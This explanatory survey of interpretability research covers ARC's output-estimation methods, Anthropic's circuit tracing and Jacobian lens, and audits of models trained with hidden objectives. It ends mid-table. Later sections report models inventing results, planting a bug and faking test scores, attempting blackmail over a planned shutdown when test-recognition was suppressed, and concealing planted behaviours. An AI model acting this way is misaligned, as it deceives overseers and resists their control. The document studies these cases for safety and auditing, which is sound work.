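If $c$ is 1,000 bits long, there are about $10^{301}$ possible contexts, and no explanation the size of the network could list the answer for each one. The bound only has to hold on average over contexts, because some networks could treat $c$ as a program and run it, and no explanation written beforehand could cover every program.

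ARC supports the conjecture with the example of a circuit that has 100 true-or-false inputs. A crude estimate is that it outputs "true" half the time, but the actual figure is 49%, a difference that about 10,000 random runs would reveal. ARC argues that a difference this large must have an explainable cause. Several gates might use the same inputs, which would make their outputs correlated. Or the output might depend only on the first ten inputs and happen to be true for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing further explains the 49% in that case, but an algorithm can use the fact that only ten inputs matter to check all 1,024 combinations.

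If an algorithm has time to check only 512 cases, it can count half of the rest as true. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random runs would give. This improvement is not dramatic, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC hopes that an algorithm that can match sampling on every network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

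### From one layer to the next

ARC's best results are for networks with random weights, which have no structure that an explanation would need to describe. The method, cumulant propagation, starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the neurons' average values. The second-order ones are their variances and covariances, i.e. how much each neuron varies and how much each pair varies together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The calculation goes as follows:

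1. The inputs are independent and Gaussian, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so all their other cumulants are zero.
2. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. The cumulants of the sums follow exactly from those of the values.
3. The neurons then apply ReLU. The algorithm approximates it by a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's values usually lie, and works out the new cumulants up to some maximum order $K$.
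4. It repeats the last two steps for every layer. The first-order cumulants at the output are the estimate.

Treating a neuron's input as Gaussian can cause errors even in a tiny network. Consider two neurons that compute $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussian inputs. Both sums have a variance of 1, and their covariance is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. After ReLU, each neuron has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ and a variance of about 0.34. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, the difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.68. Apart from rounding, the calculation is exact up to this point. Treating the difference as Gaussian gives a mean after ReLU of $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.33$, but the true mean is about 0.28. The Gaussian fits poorly because the difference is exactly zero a quarter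 of the time, when ReLU has set both earlier neurons to zero.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, so the sums are much closer to Gaussian, and the higher cumulants can correct much of the remaining error. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast the error shrinks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. With $n$ neurons per layer, one run takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling needs about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations for a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. The paper proves that its fastest algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ for the same error.

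The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers, and only when the required squared error is about $1/n^2$ or smaller. It also assumes polynomial activations instead of ReLU, though Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof. It guarantees that the algorithm beats sampling once the network is wide enough, but doesn't give the required width.

The algorithm separately calculates the cumulant terms in which a neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a wide network its higher powers are tiny and the algorithm can drop them. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping the same terms for variance would leave an error however wide the network is. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

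They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and got the correct averages from about 17 billion runs of each network. The comparison is with sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result of the fastest versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when $K$ reaches 4 |

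Errors build up with depth, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error for $L$ hidden layers grows roughly like $(L/n)^K$. The programs also save operations rather than time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

The results for rare events are probably more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of networks with four hidden layers to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695. Their algorithm had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of about one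 in 570,000. It beat the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

### Random weights and trained weights

None of these networks had been trained. Cumulant propagation works on them because their activations are close to Gaussian, and low-order cumulants capture most of the difference from a Gaussian. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter much more. ARC found that the accuracy of the ten-parameter AlgZoo network depended on pairs of coefficients that training had made almost exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a random network.

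ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the explanation after each step of gradient descent. ARC considers its result only part of the base case, because the methods break down in deep networks. To improve them, ARC started a public contest in 2026 with a prize pool of at least $100,000. In the current phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so the contest is also a reasonable test of ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods will win.

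ARC has also obtained estimates for other random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula made up of many short clauses. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports results that roughly match or beat sampling on most of these problems.

There are far fewer results for trained networks. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the largest cumulants after training may not be the low-order ones.

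Earlier experiments on small language models give some idea of how much work remains. Hilton and Gabriel Wu used transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters. They estimated the probability that the model's top choice for the next token would be a specific token they had picked at random, such as "tree". The true probabilities, which they measured with a billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about as much computation as 100,000 runs. Their best method based on the model's internals split the final activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turned 100,000 runs into about ten billion combinations.

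Hilton's method estimated the probability of rare events in these trained models better than plain sampling, but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for having chosen them. Hilton doesn't consider this result conclusive, because his method looked only at the last layer, and importance sampling would fail on a trigger that nobody can find.

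### Explaining a network while it trains

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a suitable explanation exists, and finding it could be impossible in practice. Suppose a network contains Hilton's 2032 trigger and someone has scrambled its weights so that they reveal only its behaviour. Cryptographers call this indistinguishability obfuscation, and ARC treats it as the worst case. (Strictly, it guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that give the same output for every input.) An explanation of the trigger would still exist, but nobody could get it from the finished weights.

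ARC's plan to build the explanation during training has a formal version, which ARC calls "train and explain". Let $T$ be a training procedure that turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta = T(s)$. The conjecture is that for every such procedure there is an explaining procedure $E$ that takes the same seed, produces an explanation $\pi = E(s)$, and needs at most a fixed multiple of the time that training takes:

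$$\text{Time}(E) \le O(\text{Time}(T))$$

The estimate must then be as good as sampling on average over seeds and contexts. Given the seed, $E$ can follow every gradient step and record structure before later training can hide it. The explanation is still about the finished network, but finding it may require the training recipe. If explaining a network takes as much compute as training it, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

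Some claims in such an explanation would be impossible to check against the weights. For example, a training procedure might draw a huge number of random networks and keep the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. Nothing inside that network explains its average. The explaining procedure followed the selection but can only record that it happened, so the estimation algorithm has to accept the record without checking it. That seems acceptable if the developer runs the explaining procedure, but accepting an explanation from someone else would be risky.

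It is also unclear what these explanations should look like. ARC's best guess is a compressed description of the weights, such as a more structured distribution that they could plausibly have been drawn from at random. An unusual network would then be typical of that distribution, and methods for random networks might work on it. The series of ever longer and faster programs for AlphaZero is a version of this idea. But ARC doesn't think compressing the weights is quite right, because a network might first pass its weights through a function that nobody can reverse. The explanation may then need to compress that function's output instead.

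### Training against the estimate

If ARC could produce such estimates for large models, it hopes to use them in training as well as testing. It would estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is small enough. Ordinary training does not account for a dangerous event that never occurs in the training data. But if the estimate includes that event, gradient descent could adjust the weights to lower it, because a computer can calculate how the estimate depends on each weight.

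Wu and colleagues tried this on a very small scale. They trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with sixteen, using only estimates of how different the two networks' outputs were. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training changes them.

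Training against an estimate can also make a kind of failure more likely if the estimation algorithm overlooks it, even while the estimate keeps improving. ARC therefore wants the explanation to cover everything the model learns, including facts that no human knows, so that the model can't base a plan on something the estimate leaves out. Nobody has yet demonstrated this with a trained network.

Real data pose a further difficulty because the theory mostly assumes that inputs come from a known distribution. Studying a chatbot's weights will not show how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, because training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, whereas nobody has optimised the world to do so. But in a language model, facts about the world are hard to separate from facts about the model. It writes "Obama" after "Barack"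 because people do, and nothing inside the model explains why they do. If the developers also accepted "the model behaves well when asked" as a fact about the data that needs no explanation, they would miss the kind of deception they were looking for. ARC has spent very little time on real data, or on defining which outcomes a model should aim for.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he again became the organisation's head, Christiano divides its programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training it, and he gives this less than even odds. He says anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems,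 but nobody can yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

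## What has been read in large language models

ARC's methods can't yet estimate how a trained network the size of a chatbot will behave. Researchers have learned about the computations inside large language models through less exact methods, and they check the results by intervening on the model. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed studies of this kind. The first, from 2025, traces how a model gets from a single prompt to its next word. The second, from 2026, lists words that a model is ready to produce but hasn't written.

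### Tracing one prompt

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between the tokens of a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Because of superposition, a neuron in an MLP layer usually responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of how the neurons influence one another would be very hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a more readable replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has far more units than the original layers have neurons, but only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise. These units are its features. At layer $\ell$ it computes

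$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ contains the model's activations at that layer, $a^\ell$ the activity of the features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the replacement's copy of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. Gradient descent adjusts the weight tables $W$ so that the copy is accurate and few features are active. The largest replacement the researchers trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

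With the replacement trained, the researchers study one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, record how attention moves information between tokens, and keep these attention patterns fixed.
2. They put the features in place of the MLP layers. Since the copy is imperfect, they add whatever it gets wrong as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and connects to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions.
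4. They remove the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. They look at texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group similar features by hand.
6. They raise or lower groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The evidence that the diagram is right comes from the interventions in the last step, not from the replacement giving the same output as the original on that prompt, which the error nodes guarantee.

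*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and activated the "Texas" and "Austin" features that Amodei describes. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the "Dallas" features made it name other state capitals. These results are hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin. But the diagram also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model may have used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

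### A rhyme chosen in advance

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had represented possible rhymes before the line began. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the word "rabbit", they found an important part of the circuit at the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Because language models produce one token at a time, they had expected the model to improvise until the end of the line and only then choose a word that rhymes.

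This might have been a by-product that the model didn't use, so the researchers intervened:

- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".
- When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem, this affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. At other tokens it had no effect.
- The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" in the middle of the line, by activating features for comparisons. Suppressing them changed this word too.
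- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

In one of these poems the first line ended with "light", and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense but no longer rhymes. The feature therefore seems to act as a target for the rest of the line, even when it breaks the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, because the model had more than one candidate ending and the chosen one shaped the words before it.

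Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model used to study it may lack features for the planned words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by running several calculations in parallel. For 36 + 59, one group of features represents the approximate sizes of the two numbers and produces an estimate near 92. Another group represents only the last digits, 6 and 9, and produces the last digit of the sum, 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

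The model combines the last digits using what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, for example one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". A short argument by Ameisen and colleagues explains why it needs this intermediate step. Before the threshold, the input to a feature is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second. If $f(a, b)$ is this input, then

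$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)$$

A single step can't produce a clean feature for a sum, such as "the sum is 5". The step adds a separate contribution from each digit, so the feature's values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both sums of 5, that total is positive. At least one of the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then be positive, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model can, however, first recognise particular pairs of digits and then combine them.

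The interventions mostly confirmed the diagram. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98, as we would expect if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but it produced 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

This method looks quite different from the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network, though Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of similar rotations when larger language models add. Ameisen and colleagues regard many of their features as coarse and fine versions of the rotation method, but others, such as a feature for numbers that begin with 9, don't fit.

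Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the computation for this longer prompt and found the same parallel calculations as before, with nothing that corresponds to carrying. Training did not require the model's explanation to match its computation, and the researchers suggest that it learned whatever calculations gave right answers, but learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written.

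Anyone who could only read the model's answers would have believed a wrong account of how it adds, even if the model was not hiding anything. This happened in arithmetic, where people can check both the result and the method. The model gave its explanation after the answer, though, and steps written beforehand can help produce the answer. Even those steps can mislead. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the prompt suggested an answer to a maths problem, and the model worked backwards from it to make up an intermediate value.

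The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There the model had to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone testing how the model adds would probably not have thought to look at bibliographies.

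### What the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The cases they publish are all successes, and even in these they think they have found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on its own, without error nodes. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, after they excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

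For some prompts, the diagram is missing the parts researchers want to understand. In one example, the model refused a request to write malware that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost everything in the diagram for the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell what had led to the refusal. The replacement handles such prompts poorly because it was trained on little similar data. This is a weakness in a safety tool, since people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

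Other gaps come from the design of the method:

| What the method does | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Keeps the attention patterns fixed | Why the model looks at one token and not another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed that the model picked the letter next to 1945, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. |
| Shows only active features | Features whose absence matters. The model has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to know why these features were off. |
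| Traces one prompt | Whether the model uses the same circuit elsewhere. The researchers can calculate connections that hold for all prompts, but these can include large ones between features that are never active together, which have no effect on what the model does. |

The labels are also uncertain. Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to suggest some of them but generally found human labels more reliable. People made mistakes too, even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Judging only from example texts, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. The researchers expect far more confusion among dozens of slightly different features related to refusing a request.

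A feature may also be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active for all of them. They found only features that were active for some of the prompts, and in larger replacement models the features were narrower still.

More seriously, the replacement can give the right output by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy network of true-or-false values whose real circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of direct connections, which the usual penalty on active features favors. In the Dallas example, a transcoder could use one fewer feature by connecting "Dallas" straight to "Austin" and skipping "Texas". The direct connection that Lindsey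 and colleagues found may therefore exist in the original model or only in the replacement. The two-step route is better supported, because they tested it by swapping states in the original model. The 2026 paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

Ameisen and colleagues had already measured a related weakness. When they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. So the diagrams are probably more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of them.

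Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model. Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous, and that a method detects a quarter of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A model that passes still has about a one in 133 chance of being dangerous.

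Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't require training a replacement. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words a given set of activations would make a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes:

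$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ contains the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ contains those of the last layer at the same token or a later one. The slopes describe how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would alter $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The researchers average them over the tokens of a thousand texts, so $J_\ell$ describes the activations' general effect rather than their effect in one sentence. $W_U$ is the model's own table for converting last-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. Once $J_\ell$ is known, computing the list takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

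For example, one prompt was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

Each word in the vocabulary has a direction in the activations, which makes interventions easy. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the activations lay along the directions for two words, swapped the two values, and left the rest unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer to a question about number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

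The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the exchange would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

It is no surprise that these directions affect what a model says, since the method selects them for that. Their role in unspoken steps is more interesting. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 90 questions by first finding each intermediate concept without the lens, as the average activations for prompts that imply the concept minus the average over all the concepts. They then split the result into a part made up of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder:

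| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the representation's variance | Questions where the answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The part made up of lens directions | roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | roughly 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original values | roughly 85–90% | 6% |

A small part of the representation accounted for most of the effect on the answers to these questions. The rest had some effect, mostly because later layers used it to write the concept back into the lens directions.

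The method also supports the finding about rhymes in a newer model, Sonnet 4.5. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead.

### Computations that bypass the lens

A word can appear in the lens without being used for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, one of them in Spanish, and replaced the model's representation of each passage's language with that of another language. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the passage French, and when they asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence,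 although the lens had shown "Spanish" in those tasks too.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. In another test, the model continued passages whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, which requires information about the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

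Gurnee and colleagues describe the computations that don't depend on the lens directions as automatic. When they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 still did almost as well on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but it failed nearly all the questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. Its performance on school maths problems suffered less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

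They compare this division to the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged questions with an Anthropic researcher while Anthropic was still revising the paper. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

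The lens has other limits that matter more for reading a model. It can identify a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction in a text that the model reads, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words are related, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. When the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, the model gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanging numbers worked worst.

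Sometimes the lists make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a single-word name, or something meaningful that people fail to recognise. This problem may grow as models learn things that people don't know. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in whole sentences, which allows more complicated descriptions but also makes it easier for the model to invent something.

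### Readings in safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a conversation that Anthropic had discussed in the system card for Opus 4.5, the document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. An automated tester had invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned made-up search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model didn't mention these claims and instead reported interpretability progress that it had invented. It is hard to tell from the reply alone whether the model had overlooked the results, believed them and concealed them, or taken them for a trick. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which favours the last explanation but doesn't excuse the invented progress.

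They also went back to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. In one, the model had to find a bug in a large program, failed, and decided to insert one itself and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

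An auditor could have discovered both deceptions from the transcripts, which included the model's edits. The readings add evidence that the model represented its action as fake while taking it, which makes an honest mistake less likely. This does not mean that the readings influenced the decision to release Opus 4.6.

A test of Sonnet 4.5 is more relevant to such decisions because acting on the readings changed the result. The model played an assistant with access to a company's emails, and learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. But the lens had shown "fake" and "fictional" early on, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such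 words and word fragments, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

This suggests that the clean result was partly due to the model recognising the test. It still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong in any situation. As with other interventions, removing the model's representations of "fictional" and "experiment" may put it in a state that never occurs in use. Even so, the blackmail rate of 13 in 180 is more useful for deciding on a release than a zero that may depend on the model knowing it is being tested.

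### How complete a reading has to be

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they should try to explain with these methods. Pragmatic researchers prefer to start with a practical problem, such as finding out whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and use the simplest method that helps. Ambitious researchers want to keep working towards explanations of whole networks, or to train networks that are easier to explain, because a partial explanation can't rule out exceptions in the parts it doesn't cover.

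The blackmail test is a good example for the pragmatic side, because the researchers needed to know very little about the rest of Sonnet 4.5 and could check their reading by its effect on behaviour. Simple methods also did surprisingly well. Gurnee and colleagues write that the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output table directly to the middle layers, shows much of the same structure, though less reliably in the earlier layers. The ambitious approach has achieved little so far, even for small networks, and ARC still can't fully explain one with 432 parameters.

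The experiments on line breaks and Spanish passages support the ambitious side by showing that a model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens, or keep using information after researchers change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a bad habit could also bypass the lens if training had reinforced it often enough, so they don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. A pragmatic researcher could reply that developers can combine several imperfect methods, but this helps much less if all the methods miss the same kinds of computation.

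Lindsey and colleagues defend open-ended exploration for a different reason. A probe may be enough to test a guess about what a model is doing, but they expect making the guess to become the harder part as models become more capable. Their own first guess about the rhymes was wrong, and they found the planned words only because they had traced the whole prompt. When the method works, an experienced researcher can often identify the main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two. This doesn't require a complete explanation of the network, so pragmatic researchers can do it too. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler, more targeted methods will remain useful, especially if AI systems help make the guesses.

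## Tests on models with a known hidden behaviour

In the blackmail test, removing the directions for words such as "fictional" changed what Sonnet 4.5 did. That shows the directions mattered, but not that "fictional" was the right label for them. Removing a direction that tracks stilted writing might have had the same effect. Researchers can't settle this by studying an ordinary model for longer, because they have no independent record of what it represents.

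Researchers can train a model to have a particular secret or bad habit and not to admit it. They then ask people or programs that don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know what they trained into the model, they can check the answers.

### An invented study from Oxford

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) introduced a model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, errors included. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the version they later audited, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training had two stages:

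1. The model learned from documents about an invented paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others are not, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

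An auditor who notices only the chocolate has found a symptom. The task is to discover the aim behind it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the model's objective without being told it. The same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They gave the agent a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder resembles the transcoder in circuit tracing, but it copies a layer's activations instead of replacing a computation.

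Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search those documents, and a developer can search the training data directly. In their own audit, agents with access to the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the training data, which mostly searched data from the later stages. For this model, agents could therefore find the hidden behaviour from part of the training data, without examining the network, because that data included a written description of it.

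### Questioning and looking inside

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a fictional assistant with one of 14 planted, hidden behaviours. One assistant flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. At first the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected those replies, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half the models they also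 penalised the original replies, which made these models less likely to disclose the behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
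|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The auditor fixes the start of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering, which adds an "honest" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

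The three best tools never use the model's activations. Five tools do: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Confessions penalised? | Average effect of the five inside-looking tools |
|---|---|---|
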